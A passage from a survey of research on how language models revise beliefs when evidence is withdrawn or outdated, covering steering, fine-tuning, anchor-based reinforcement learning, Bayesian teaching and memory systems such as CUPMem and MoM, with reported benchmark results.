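The circuit-game figures are a fairer guide to how well steering works than the rule-game figures. The researchers chose where and how strongly to steer by trying many settings on the same rule-game examples that they used for scoring, then applied the best settings unchanged to the circuit game. The untrained model had also got all of those rule-game examples wrong, so the test could count wrong answers that steering corrected but not right answers that it made wrong.

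Park and colleagues measured the effect of an intervention on both keep and update cases. They derived a direction from instructions to reassess the evidence and added it at different layers, the successive stages of a model's computation. At some layers it improved both kinds of case, while at others it improved one and harmed the other. The best layer was the same for both kinds in Qwen3-14B but not in Gemma-3-12B. These exploratory results on training examples suggest that a direction that works in one model may need to be adjusted for another.

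### Training on withdrawn evidence

Park and colleagues also trained five small models on withdrawal cases, using the right answers as examples to copy. They trained each model on each task separately, then tested whether training on the candidate task helped with the others. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points.

| Task | Keep cases, trained on this task | Update cases, trained on this task | Keep cases, trained on candidates | Update cases, trained on candidates |
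|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | +44.5 | +9.2 | | |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

Training on the task itself raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the candidate task's keep cases from 17.1% to 99.8%, and the model still made no errors on update cases.

Very little of this carried over. On FOLIO, training on the candidates mostly raised one kind of accuracy while lowering the other. Gemma-3-4B gained 23.4 points on keep cases and lost 12.4 on update cases, as if it had learned to say "unknown" less often. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy on both.

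This contrasts with the transfer between BeliefTrack's two games, probably because those games are so alike. In all the withdrawal tasks, a conclusion may have other support, but each task requires a different kind of reasoning to find it. The trained models may also have learned the patterns of a task instead of how to go back to the evidence. After training, blocking their direct attention to both the scores and their earlier answer lowered accuracy on the candidate task by only 0.1 points, which fits either explanation.

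### Anchoring a conversation to the complete problem

Models that get lost when a problem arrives in parts can often solve it when they read it all at once. Chen and colleagues used this ability as a guide for training. They selected conversations in which a model did worse than it would have done with the complete problem, and rewarded its final reply with

reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, plus anchor score / *G*

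where *G* is the number of replies compared at a time. The anchor score measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply if it had read the complete problem in one message. If the words of the reply would have had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

anchor score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A four-word reply with word probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.87. If the last probability is 0.1, the score falls to 0.50. In the example of John's physical therapy, the complete problem doesn't mention insurance, so the original model would hardly ever have written steps that subtract an insurance payment. Dividing the score by *G* keeps it small enough that a wrong answer can't outscore a right one.

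Chen and colleagues trained four small models, with 3 to 7 billion weights, only on maths problems. The table shows average accuracy, and its last column shows whether the training carried over to writing code.

| Training | Maths given in parts | Maths with corrected values | Code given in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 66.8% | 26.1% |
| Copying right answers | 67.0% | 63.9% | 28.4% |
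| Reward for right answers only | 72.2% | 76.8% | 29.7% |
| Reward with the anchor | 78.1% | 77.6% | 34.1% |

Copying right answers helped when the user supplied missing information but hurt when the user corrected wrong values. Reinforcement learning improved results in both cases. For corrections, the reward for right answers produced nearly all the gain, and the anchor added less than a point. The anchor helped more when information arrived in parts. The gain on code came largely from Qwen3-4B, which rose from 37.0% to 55.2%, while the other three models gained 3.6 to 6.5 points.

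After training, the models still used what they had said before, but more selectively. GPT-4o rated them as following their earlier reasoning closely in conversations that the untrained model had ended with a right answer, and less closely in conversations that it had ended badly. Before training, the ratings had been nearly the same for both. The trained models also summarised long documents about as well as before or better, which requires using earlier text.

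Another approach trains models to wait to answer until they have enough information. With this training, Qwen2.5-7B kept 76.4% of its one-message score when information arrived in parts, compared with 74.4% for the anchor and 54.6% with no further training. Waiting doesn't help when a user starts with a complete problem that contains a mistake, because the model has no reason to wait and must revise its answer later.

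The anchor can only pull a model towards what it can already do with the complete problem, and the training assumes that the user provides all the information without being asked. But training on the anchor score alone, without checking whether the answer was right, worked almost as well, so the method is promising for advice and other tasks that have no answer key.

### Learning from a Bayesian reasoner

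A right-or-wrong reward trains a model poorly when the evidence supports only an estimate. Suppose an assistant recommends flights to a traveller who has once picked a cheap flight over a fast one. That choice slightly favours recommending the cheap flight, but next time she picks the fast one. If we train the model on her new choice, we wrongly teach it that her earlier choice favoured the fast flight.

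In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to copy the predictions of a program that follows Bayes' rule, including its wrong predictions. Without such training, models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can learn probabilistic reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains.

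A follow-up on the flight task, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), found that a model trained on the Bayesian program's outputs came close to following Bayes' rule, while a model trained on true answers fell short. The middle layers of the Bayes-trained model encoded quantities from Bayes' rule, and the model used them to some extent when it made a recommendation. When the researchers swapped these internal beliefs between the two models, part of the Bayes-trained model's advantage transferred too. The training therefore seems to have improved both the model's running estimate and the choices it based on that estimate.

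The choice of teacher matters more than how well the student copies it. In one comparison in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B replaced a Bayesian program as the teacher and solved 0.2% of circuit puzzles within 18 turns and 7.8% of film-preference puzzles within 10. Yet the students matched Llama more closely than they matched any other teacher, because its behaviour was the most predictable.

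Someone also has to be able to write the Bayesian program. That is possible for flights described by a few features such as price and duration, but nobody has a formula for how much a remark about dry heat should lower the probability that a user still lives in Portland.

### Marking stored facts as outdated

The remedies so far try to make the model better at sorting old information from new when it answers. Chao and colleagues' memory system, CUPMem, does this sorting when a new message arrives. It files facts about the user under headings such as health or routine and marks each one as current, outdated, or unknown. "Unknown" means that the old value is unsafe to use and nothing has replaced it.

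When the cyclist mentions his broken leg, the system would handle the message in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the new fact and files it under health.
2. The system gathers older notes that the news might affect. It looks under the same heading, under headings that a change in health could affect, such as the commute, and among the notes that a general search returns.
3. A language model decides for each old note whether to keep it, mark it outdated, replace it, or mark the matter unknown.

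The note about cycling to work would become outdated, and his current way of commuting would be unknown. When he next asks for advice, the answering model relies only on the current notes, treats the outdated ones as history, and must not assume the old value still holds where the current one is unknown.

With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, this raised the overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%.

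| Type of conflict and question | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct question | 30.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Same fact, presupposes the old fact | 0.0% | 78.0% | 30.0% |
| Same fact, practical request | 11.0% | 32.0% | 71.0% |
| Linked facts, direct question | 9.5% | 89.0% | 69.0% |
| Linked facts, presupposes the old fact | 0.0% | 75.0% | 14.0% |
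| Linked facts, practical request | 1.5% | 43.0% | 55.0% |

The gain is largest on questions worded as if the old fact were still true, where models usually do worst. It is much smaller on practical requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro does better without such a record. A status mark identifies what the answering model must not assume. To give good unprompted advice, the model must also recognize that the current facts are relevant to the request, and GPT-4o-mini may be too weak for that. Combining the record with a stronger answering model would test this explanation.

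STALE doesn't measure whether CUPMem discards facts that are still true, because every case in it involves a fact that has lapsed. A system that marked every old note as outdated would answer all the direct questions correctly. A fair test would add cases where the old fact still holds. For example, the cyclist might mention that his brother broke a leg, and the test would check that the system keeps the note about cycling. Revising too readily would do more damage here than in an ordinary chat, because a note wrongly marked as outdated affects every later conversation.

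### Rules for choosing between old and new

When statements come with dates or numbers, a program can choose the latest one without relying on a language model. A program that reliably deleted obsolete statements would have prevented every error in the four-statement experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues, because both models answered perfectly when the obsolete statement was absent.

Deciding which statements conflict is difficult. One question in the same data is about the sport associated with a flanker, and the older statement gives "rugby union" while the newer one gives "rugby". A program has to decide whether this is a change or a looser way of saying the same thing.

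The rule "the newest statement wins" also always updates, so it gets every genuine change right but fails whenever the latest message is a rumour, a mistake or an old report that arrived late. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a more cautious program that applies fixed rules when several AI agents write contradictory entries into a shared memory. Compared with letting the newest entry win, the program reduced the rate of wrong overwrites by 67.8% on questions answered by several providers and by 45.3% on artificial memory data.

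The program also settled fewer cases, which would by itself reduce wrong overwrites. Accuracy on the cases it did settle rose in all three tests, but the rise was statistically significant only on the artificial data. The program therefore gives up some updates to avoid errors, which makes more sense when a person can review the disputed entries than when an agent has to act at once.

The benefit of using a more complex method than trusting the newest statement depends on the text. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help*, Singh (2026) built a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and adjusts it by Bayes' rule. On three ordinary conversations from a standard test, replacing this with a rule that trusts the newest statement did not reduce accuracy, because people in such conversations rarely contradict themselves with unreliable information. On a test Singh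 designed with contradictory sources of differing reliability, the probabilistic memory scored 100, a language model reading the raw notes scored 90, and the newest-statement rule scored 67.

The memory estimated reliability from wording, so "I think" counted for less than a flat assertion. This is easy to exploit, and a confidently phrased false statement received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore caps trust in any statement at the level of trust in its source.

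*MoM* (2026) describes a memory system that can record a conflict between two statements and leave it open when the evidence doesn't yet favor either. In 140 trials, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with no clue to which was newer or more reliable, and a later check settled the location. MoM flagged the conflict every time someone asked before the check, and answered correctly 97.9% of the time after it. A system that kept all the text flagged the conflict in 96.4% of trials, but answered correctly after the check in only 57.1%. Graphiti, a memory tool that usually picks one report as soon as the second arrives, answered correctly after the check in 39.3%.

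Leaving the conflict unresolved keeps the system from discarding a sound report or holding on to a wrong one, and it still changes its answer when there is a reason to. The trials made that change easy because each ended with an explicit check. The cyclist's messages include no such check, so the system would have to infer that the broken leg settled the conflict.
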